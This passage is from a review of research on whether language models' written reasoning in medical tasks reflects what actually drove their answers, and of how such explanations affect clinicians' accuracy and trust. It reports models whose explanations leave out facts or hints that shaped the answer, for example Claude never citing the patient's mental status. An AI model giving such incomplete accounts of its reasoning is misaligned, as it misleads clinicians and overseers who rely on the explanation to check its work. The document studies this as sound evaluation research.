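The team also measured how often the explanations implied that each fact had influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across the facts in a question. It is near 1 if the explanations regularly include the facts that affect the answer and leave out the rest, and negative if they tend to include the facts that affect it least.

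On 30 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the average faithfulness score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plausible ranges are too wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) to show which model was the most faithful. The results suggest that all three named some of the right facts and missed others.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low, and she is alert and oriented on arrival. She insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and hospital meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, inpatient psychiatric care, antidepressants and appetite stimulants.

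| Fact | Claude: effect | Claude: share of explanations | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's answer depended more on the patient's mental status than on any other fact, but Claude never mentioned mental status in its explanations. It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. Mental status could be a good reason for choosing therapy over inpatient care, since an alert patient may be safe to treat outside hospital. But a doctor relying on the explanations would not know to check it.

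The correlation for this question was −0.27 for Claude, with a plausible range of −0.75 to 0.22. For GPT-4o, none of the three facts had much effect, and a correlation computed from such small effects is mostly noise. The method is therefore better for finding suspicious omissions than for reliably scoring a single explanation.

The test is also less reliable when facts overlap. If two facts both point to an eating disorder, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model used both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing several facts at once. GPT-4o also sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions.

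The same problem weakens another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the steps often did not determine it.

But they removed text from the question, not from the reasoning, and exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, light skin and large vacuoles in the white blood cells. A model could use all four clues and still recognise Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder, after the silver hair was removed from the question.

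They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, the correction rate is based on only about eight wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy fell by two points because the removals made more answers wrong than they corrected.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and edited the model's written reasoning by adding mistakes, cutting it short or rewording it. They then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer whatever its reasoning contains, the answer probably depends little on that reasoning.

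Bhowal and Mahanta adapted this approach to medical images in a test called CoT-Mediate. They ran it on LLaVA-Med and the smallest version of MedGemma, giving each model 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of clinicians' questions about scans. The main results cover the questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no, which numbered 515 and 521 for the two models.

One of LLaVA-Med's explanations was "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". Suppose the question was whether the heart is enlarged, and LLaVA-Med answered "yes". GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail so that the sentence describes a heart of normal size. It also gives the answer someone would reach from the edited sentence alone, here "no". The case is eligible because this answer differs from LLaVA-Med's.

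The software then gives the model the edited sentence with the original image and question. If the model now answers "no", its answer has followed the edit. If it still answers "yes", the edit has made no difference. The score is

number of answers that change to the implied value / number of eligible cases.

Bhowal and Mahanta insert the edited sentence in two ways. In one, they label it "Evidence" in the prompt and tell the model to rely on nothing else. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be, and the model generates only the answer. They compare each answer with the one the model gives when they insert the unedited reasoning in the same way. The table shows the share of answers that followed the edit.

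| Model | Edit presented as evidence | Edit placed in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% of 463 | 73.5% of 479 |
| MedGemma | 55.9% of 388 | 61.6% of 406 |

As a control, GPT-4o-mini also reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical facts. The rewording changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content of the edits and not just the wording.

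LLaVA-Med looks mostly unfaithful by one method and mostly faithful by the other, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say how they inserted the edit. Telling the model that the text is its own does not have the same effect as placing it where the model's own output would be. When the prompt introduced the sentence as "Your own earlier finding" and dropped the instruction to rely on it, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 16.0% of cases, compared with 34.3% when the label was "Evidence". MedGemma's results barely changed with this label, although it followed the edit slightly more often when the prompt attributed it to a "senior radiologist" than to a "medical student".

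Bhowal and Mahanta think inserting text into the model's own reasoning is the stronger test, because the model can't treat that text as someone else's claim. They regard the result with labelled evidence as a lower limit on how much the reasoning matters. But the insertion also prevents the model from rechecking the image and writing a correction. Language models learn to continue a text consistently, so the higher scores may overstate how much the original reasoning mattered.

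The explanations were also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, a sentence describing its size already contains the answer, and reversing that sentence comes close to giving the model the opposite answer. LLaVA-Med also did not use the requested format, so the software had to separate its answer from its justification. If the answer came first, as in "Yes, the heart is enlarged", the justification could not have produced it, even if the model responds strongly to edited text later.

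A low score isn't always a fault, because the edited sentence is often false, and a model that detects an enlarged heart on the scan should reject a claim that the heart is normal. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6% when it received the edited reasoning as evidence. When Bhowal and Mahanta also replaced the scan with a plain grey image, the share of changed answers rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. The scan had therefore helped MedGemma reject some false statements, even though the prompt told it to use only the text. For LLaVA-Med, the same replacement raised the share by 2.4 points.

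### Left and right

The results differed greatly by the kind of detail. The table shows, for five kinds, the share of answers that followed the edit. Some groups are small, with 16 to 26 eligible cases for diagnosis and 29 or 38 for side.

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, own reasoning | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
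| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Diagnosis | 23.1% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Replacing "left" with "right" changed only one of LLaVA-Med's 29 answers when the edit was presented as evidence, and five when it was part of the model's own reasoning. This is worrying because confusing the two sides can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one. If the written side has little influence on the answer, a doctor can't use the reasoning to check which side the answer refers to.

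In Bhowal and Mahanta's figures, density and location (42.1%) both had less influence than side when the edit was in MedGemma's own reasoning. This contradicts their statement that side was the least influential detail in every condition.

Some of the weak effect may come from the test itself. For example, moving a fracture from left to right shouldn't change the answer to whether a scan shows a fracture. GPT-4o-mini decided which answer each edit implied, and no clinician checked its decisions. Bhowal and Mahanta argue that its errors largely cancel out when they compare the two ways of inserting the same edit. But the errors would not cancel out in a comparison between kinds of detail if GPT-4o-mini made more errors about sides than about presence or absence.

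### Why following an edit does not prove completeness

Return to the X-ray with the enlarged heart, and suppose that a label in the corner shows it came from a heart-failure clinic. The model has learned that patients from this clinic usually have enlarged hearts. It therefore writes "the heart is enlarged" and answers "yes", without measuring anything. The chain of influence is

clinic label → written finding → answer.

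Editing the written finding tests only whether the answer depends on that finding. If the edited finding describes a normal heart and the answer changes to "no", the model passes the test. But the model based its original finding on the clinic label, which its reasoning never mentioned, so a doctor who read that reasoning would think the model had assessed the heart.

The label could also affect the answer directly, for example by pushing the model weakly towards "yes" whatever the reasoning contains. The edit could still be strong enough to reverse the answer, so the test would not detect this direct influence. An answer that follows the edit shows that the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the reasoning lists everything else that can. Leakage causes the same difficulty in concept models.

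If a model's answer stays the same after its reasoning is edited, that does not prove the reasoning was irrelevant, because the model may have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Lanham's team deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144, perhaps because it had also memorised the result. Edited reasoning can also be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

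### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless researchers verify it in some other way. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the account must include every factor critical to the answer, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition fits awkwardly because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it, as they partly concede.

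One study used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, with additional manual checks for medicine and other high-stakes fields. In 21.7% of all the papers, and in 14 of the 35 medical ones (40%), the method or the safety argument relied on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. The medical sample is small, but that share is high given how often the cue tests contradict this assumption.

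Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the cue test wrongly classifies incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network carries out many computations in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe them all. An explanation may omit the professor's hint and still describe other factors that shaped the answer.

Their experiments used general-knowledge questions, mostly with small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the small models' explanations did not mention it, in line with earlier studies. They then ran other tests on the explanations that left out the hint. Replacing the whole explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so in those cases the explanation had influenced the answer despite not mentioning the hint.

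They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group mentions the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% in groups of 16. They conclude that much of the omission happens because a single explanation has limited space. But more samples made little difference in the small models when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer. A doctor also usually sees only one explanation, so a mention in another sample doesn't help.

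The most informative part of the reply is a mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Write x for the question, x_h for the question with the hint, r and r_h for the reasoning that the model writes in each case, and p for the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, r) − p(x, r) and indirect effect = p(x, r_h) − p(x, r).

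In an invented example, a hint favours pneumonia. The model gives pneumonia a 10% probability with its original reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. With no hint but the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint, the probability is 45%, so the indirect effect is 35 points. The hint changed the reasoning, perhaps by leading the model to stress the fever and ignore a clot in the leg, and this reasoning makes pneumonia more probable even without the hint.

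Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint in every combination of small model and dataset, although they had selected explanations that did not mention the hint. This is good evidence against the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. But the language model they used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they used explanations that contained none of the hint's words and repeated the tests with the three dots and with "unlearning", which trains a model to forget a single step.

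The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation need not record every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. They still disagree about whether an explanation can be faithful if it leaves out a factor that reversed the answer. In medicine, the omission matters either way. In the pneumonia case, the reasoning helps produce the diagnosis, but the doctor would never learn that a hint had influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava do refute a broader conclusion that people often draw from cue tests, that reasoning must be irrelevant to the answer if it omits one influence.

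Barez and colleagues also discuss a possible explanation for some of the conflicting results. A model may need to write out the steps to reach the answer to a hard problem, so the steps have to influence the answer, whereas on an easy problem it can produce an answer first and justify it afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

Many of the medical tests are also limited because they use questions that models may be able to answer without written reasoning. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of Afolabi's unaltered exam questions correctly. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, asking for steps lowered a typical model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, so its answers could hardly have depended much on the steps. A better test would edit the reasoning in cases that a model gets right only when it reasons.

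## How displayed reasoning changes clinicians' accuracy and trust

A doctor reading a model's reasoning has to decide whether to follow the advice based on one explanation, and she can't edit its steps or remove facts to see whether the answer changes. Whether or not the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, it could help her by pointing out a finding she had missed, or mislead her by making a wrong diagnosis look well supported. Researchers test the effect of explanations by giving clinicians AI advice with and without them and comparing the clinicians' diagnoses.

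### Trust and well-placed reliance

Many of these studies ask clinicians how much they trust the system. Reported trust is an opinion, and it can rise whether or not the increase is justified. Reliance is whether clinicians act on the system's advice, and it is well placed when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Over-reliance means following incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

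*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses an example to show that how often people follow an AI's advice is not enough to judge their reliance on it. Suppose an AI is right on two of three yes-or-no cases, and a doctor follows it on two of the three. She gets all three right if she overrides the wrong answer, but only one right if she follows the wrong answer and overrides a right one.

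For yes-or-no diagnoses in general, let p be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that clinicians follow, and w the share of its wrong answers that they follow. Then

clinicians' accuracy = p·f + (1 − p)·(1 − w).

In an invented example with two possible labels, a classifier is right 80% of the time, and clinicians follow its advice 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The clinicians are then right 86% of the time. If an explanation makes them slightly more willing to follow any advice, raising those rates to 95% and 35%, their accuracy rises to 89%, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation helped clinicians catch errors.

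### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of written reasoning. Its participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist saw the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed in a diagnosis without a list of options.

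The team randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different form of output from GPT-4, which had received the same text and images: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the last column of the table, the lower figure in each range is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong.

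| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of five) | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference is barely statistically significant, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 14.2 points. Adjusting for experience and other differences between the radiologists reduced it to 7.0 points, which is significant only at the 10% level.

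The groups also received advice of different quality. Asking GPT-4 for steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. This five-point improvement in the advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether differences in GPT-4's correctness explained the lead of step-by-step reasoning. The lead remained in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4's correctness was the same in all three formats. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI.

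These percentages could come from as few as eight cases, so the check could easily have missed a real effect. Spitzer and colleagues add that the check leaves out the cases in which AI support mattered most. But when only the step-by-step version reached the right diagnosis, the radiologists who saw it had better advice as well as a longer explanation, so any benefit in those cases could have come from either or both.

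They attribute the gain to radiologists judging the advice better when they can read the reasoning. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, because radiologists shown the list usually followed its first choice when it was wrong. The comparison with a diagnosis alone doesn't, since both groups followed wrong diagnoses at about the same rate. The two groups differed more when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, with radiologists following 94.0% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of those that came with little or none. If they had been checking the steps closely, the faulty ones should have put some of them off. The pattern looks more like persuasion, which helped here because the diagnoses were right.

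The figure for step-by-step reasoning when the advice was wrong comes from only four cases, so the reasoning may still have a modest protective effect. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than the average radiologist in any group, so a radiologist who copied all its diagnoses would have done better than average. Newer models make fewer errors, which may tempt clinicians to copy their answers and pay less attention.

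### An explanation that revealed the bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

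An unbiased model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. A biased model lowered their accuracy significantly, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly help.

The explanations were based on the X-ray image and contained the evidence a careful reader needed to spot a real fault in the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model whose explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on the cause of respiratory failure. The clinicians still didn't act on this evidence or recover the lost accuracy.

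According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted area of bone is easy to overlook or misread. Clinicians would find it much easier to reject a written statement that the model predicted pneumonia because the patient looked old, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from faithful written reasoning. However, the cue tests give little reason to expect models to write such statements.

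### More trust, little more accuracy

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a staged classifier to distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles. It looks for named features, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It then lists the features and outlines where it found them.

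The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%. A network trained to predict the label directly, without the feature annotations, scored 80%, so the readable stage had almost no effect on the system's own accuracy.

The team then tested it with 116 clinicians in three phases. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis alone and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase was not significant, and practice could also have contributed to it because all the clinicians went through the phases in the same order.

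Clinicians' trust in the system's decisions rose by 17.5% when the explanations were added, and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%. Both increases were statistically significant but small. The average trust score rose from about 6.7 to 7.0, and the average confidence score from about 7.5 to 7.8. The reported percentages are larger than these scores suggest, probably because they average the relative change for each image, so that a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%.

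Trust was also a poor guide to whether the system was reliable on a given image. Clinicians gave an average trust score of 7.55 when they agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. With explanations, trust scores were nearly identical whether the system displayed high or low certainty (6.95 and 6.96). When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped clinicians reject errors.

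A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. When 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, explanations raised their balanced accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points over AI support without explanations, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images had gained slightly more from the explanations, but the follow-up found no such link.

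Other imaging studies found similarly small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted influential parts of the image. The additional gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. Only eight studies in the review, or about one in six, had a low risk of bias.

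The average can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but some sonographers did worse with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Confidence rose with the explanations, while trust and reliance didn't change significantly.

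### Right advice that clinicians ignored

Clinicians lose accuracy when they reject correct AI advice, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, with 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees from ten countries. Each participant looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans on three separate occasions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan.

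Under-reliance was more harmful than over-reliance, and it was more common when participants were uncertain. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but they did not make reading faster.

The study later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right on 80% of the scans, which helps explain why under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who ignores 15% of the right advice makes six errors, while one who follows half of the wrong advice makes five. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily cause more errors than under-reliance.

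Yesil also reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. With that advice, a reader who is normally right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. But the comparison is with no AI at all, so the figure includes the benefit of the correct prediction and doesn't show how much the annotations added.

An annotation on a scan is also easier to check than written reasoning. If the system marks a suspected bleed, the doctor can look at that spot and decide whether she sees blood, without needing to know how the network found it.

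### Text written by a different model

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs. All the physicians saw a diagnosis and a confidence score from an image classifier, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. This is a cleaner test of displayed explanations than the radiology experiment because the source of the predictions stayed the same and only the explanation varied.

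GPT-4V wrote the explanations after the classifier, a separate model, had made its predictions. The explanations were therefore justifications of those predictions and couldn't be a record of how the classifier had reached them.

Physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with the written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true on average, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant. The plausible effect of adding the explanation ranges from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The study is evidence against a large benefit from such explanations, and weaker evidence that they do harm.

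Written explanations made the physicians better at judging their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even without a gain in accuracy, because a physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who could not identify a rash and copied the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as before. To measure resistance, the team would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer, as Spitzer and colleagues did when they measured how often advice was followed.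 Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

The effect on people without medical training was clearer. In a separate experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
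|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people were more accurate with explanations than with a bare prediction. If they behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, this advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

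The timing of AI advice may matter for professionals too. Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose first and then see the AI's advice, while others saw the advice from the start. They classed a participant as deferential if every correct diagnosis was on an image that the AI also got right. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice from the start. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and a physician who simply found the images the AI misdiagnosed too hard would also be classed as deferential. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

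### Training and feedback as protection

Like explanations, training may not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who saw error-prone output from a language model were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group. They showed substantial automation bias despite their training and access to standard medical resources.

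Ashoo also describes a test of whether junior clinicians could find false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements, and did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Experienced specialists might do better, but given these results, it is risky to assume that someone will notice an error just because it is on the screen.

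Clinicians might instead learn from experience when to distrust a system. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute tested this with 223 physicians, according to a Russian-language report, *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026). The physicians treated 60 fictional patients with an unproven drug. An AI labelled half the patients as more sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

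The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of label. The physicians still treated about 89% of the patients labelled sensitive and only 56% of the others, so many patients went without a drug that would have helped them.

In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to about 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at an average of 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, though the correct rating was 0 for both.

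The physicians treated most of the supposedly sensitive patients, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and few untreated patients to compare them with. The disease and drug were invented, so they also had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. A doctor treating real patients would have more information to judge by, but would usually get less feedback and wait longer for it.

### Telling users how the system did on similar cases

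Someone other than the clinician can track how often the software is right. The software could then display its accuracy on similar past patients instead of reasons for a diagnosis. This would help the clinician judge the system's reliability without requiring a faithful account of its computation.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested the idea with 272 US adults on a non-medical task. Participants read details such as a person's age, job and education, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

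The team trained a decision tree on whether the AI had been right, to estimate where it was likely to fail. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics. For each new person, the screen showed the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for others in the same group, for example 80% and 82.5%. The table shows the average share of correct answers over 40 people.

| Information shown | Correct answers |
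|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. They also scored slightly higher than the AI, so they must have corrected some of its errors. However, showing participants the accuracy on similar people helped no more than showing an ordinary confidence score, and it led to only one more correct answer in 40 than showing the AI's answer alone.

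How well the aid works depends on how accurate its estimates are. The team chose the examples so that half of the AI's errors came with a low accuracy or confidence figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either type of figure followed fewer of the errors with a low figure, but more of the errors with a high one, than people who saw only the AI's answer. A misleading figure could be just as persuasive in a hospital, for example when a new scanner makes past cases a poor guide to the present one.

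*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians. It describes information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is confidently wrong, but the 2025 results don't support that. When the AI was confidently wrong, people who saw this information were more likely to follow it than people who saw only the AI's answer. They followed the AI slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

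Telling people where an AI tends to fail can also change their behaviour in unintended ways. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which also used non-medical tasks, found that such descriptions improved accuracy on some tasks. Part of the gain came from people relying on the AI more in ordinary cases that the descriptions did not cover. This greater reliance helps if the AI handles those cases well, but it does not mean that people caught the errors described.

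None of these experiments compared information about similar cases with written reasoning. The closest medical comparison is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, in which 121 participants used AI advice. One group also saw the system's performance figures, another saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and a third saw example cases. Each group detected 60% to 62% of infections on average, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. Performance figures were about as useful as explanations here, and they are easier to verify because a hospital can recalculate them from its own records.

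### What a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and is not meant to rely primarily on them. A professional who can check the basis and make her own decision is a safeguard against the software's errors. Without that safeguard, the software is closer to making the decision itself, so there is a stronger case for the FDA to examine it before it is used.

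The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads X-rays can't qualify even if it explains its answer. The review condition therefore matters most for systems that work from notes and other records. More generally, the University of Michigan reports that the FDA's guidance is for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning.

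Unfaithful reasoning makes this safeguard weaker but not useless. If a model suggests pneumonia and cites fever, a cough and low oxygen, a doctor can check whether the patient has these signs and whether they justify the diagnosis. If both are true, the recommendation has medical support, however the model reached it. But the cue tests showed that the stated reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

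An incomplete explanation matters most when the evidence is mixed, because the model can cite the signs that fit its diagnosis and leave out the others. Every statement the doctor checks will then be true. To find the omission, she has to review the patient's record and consider other diagnoses herself, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

A doctor reviewing a single patient is unlikely to discover that a model depends on a misleading cue, such as the hospital's name. Detecting this requires testing the cue's effect across many cases, which a developer, hospital or regulator can do before clinicians start using the system.
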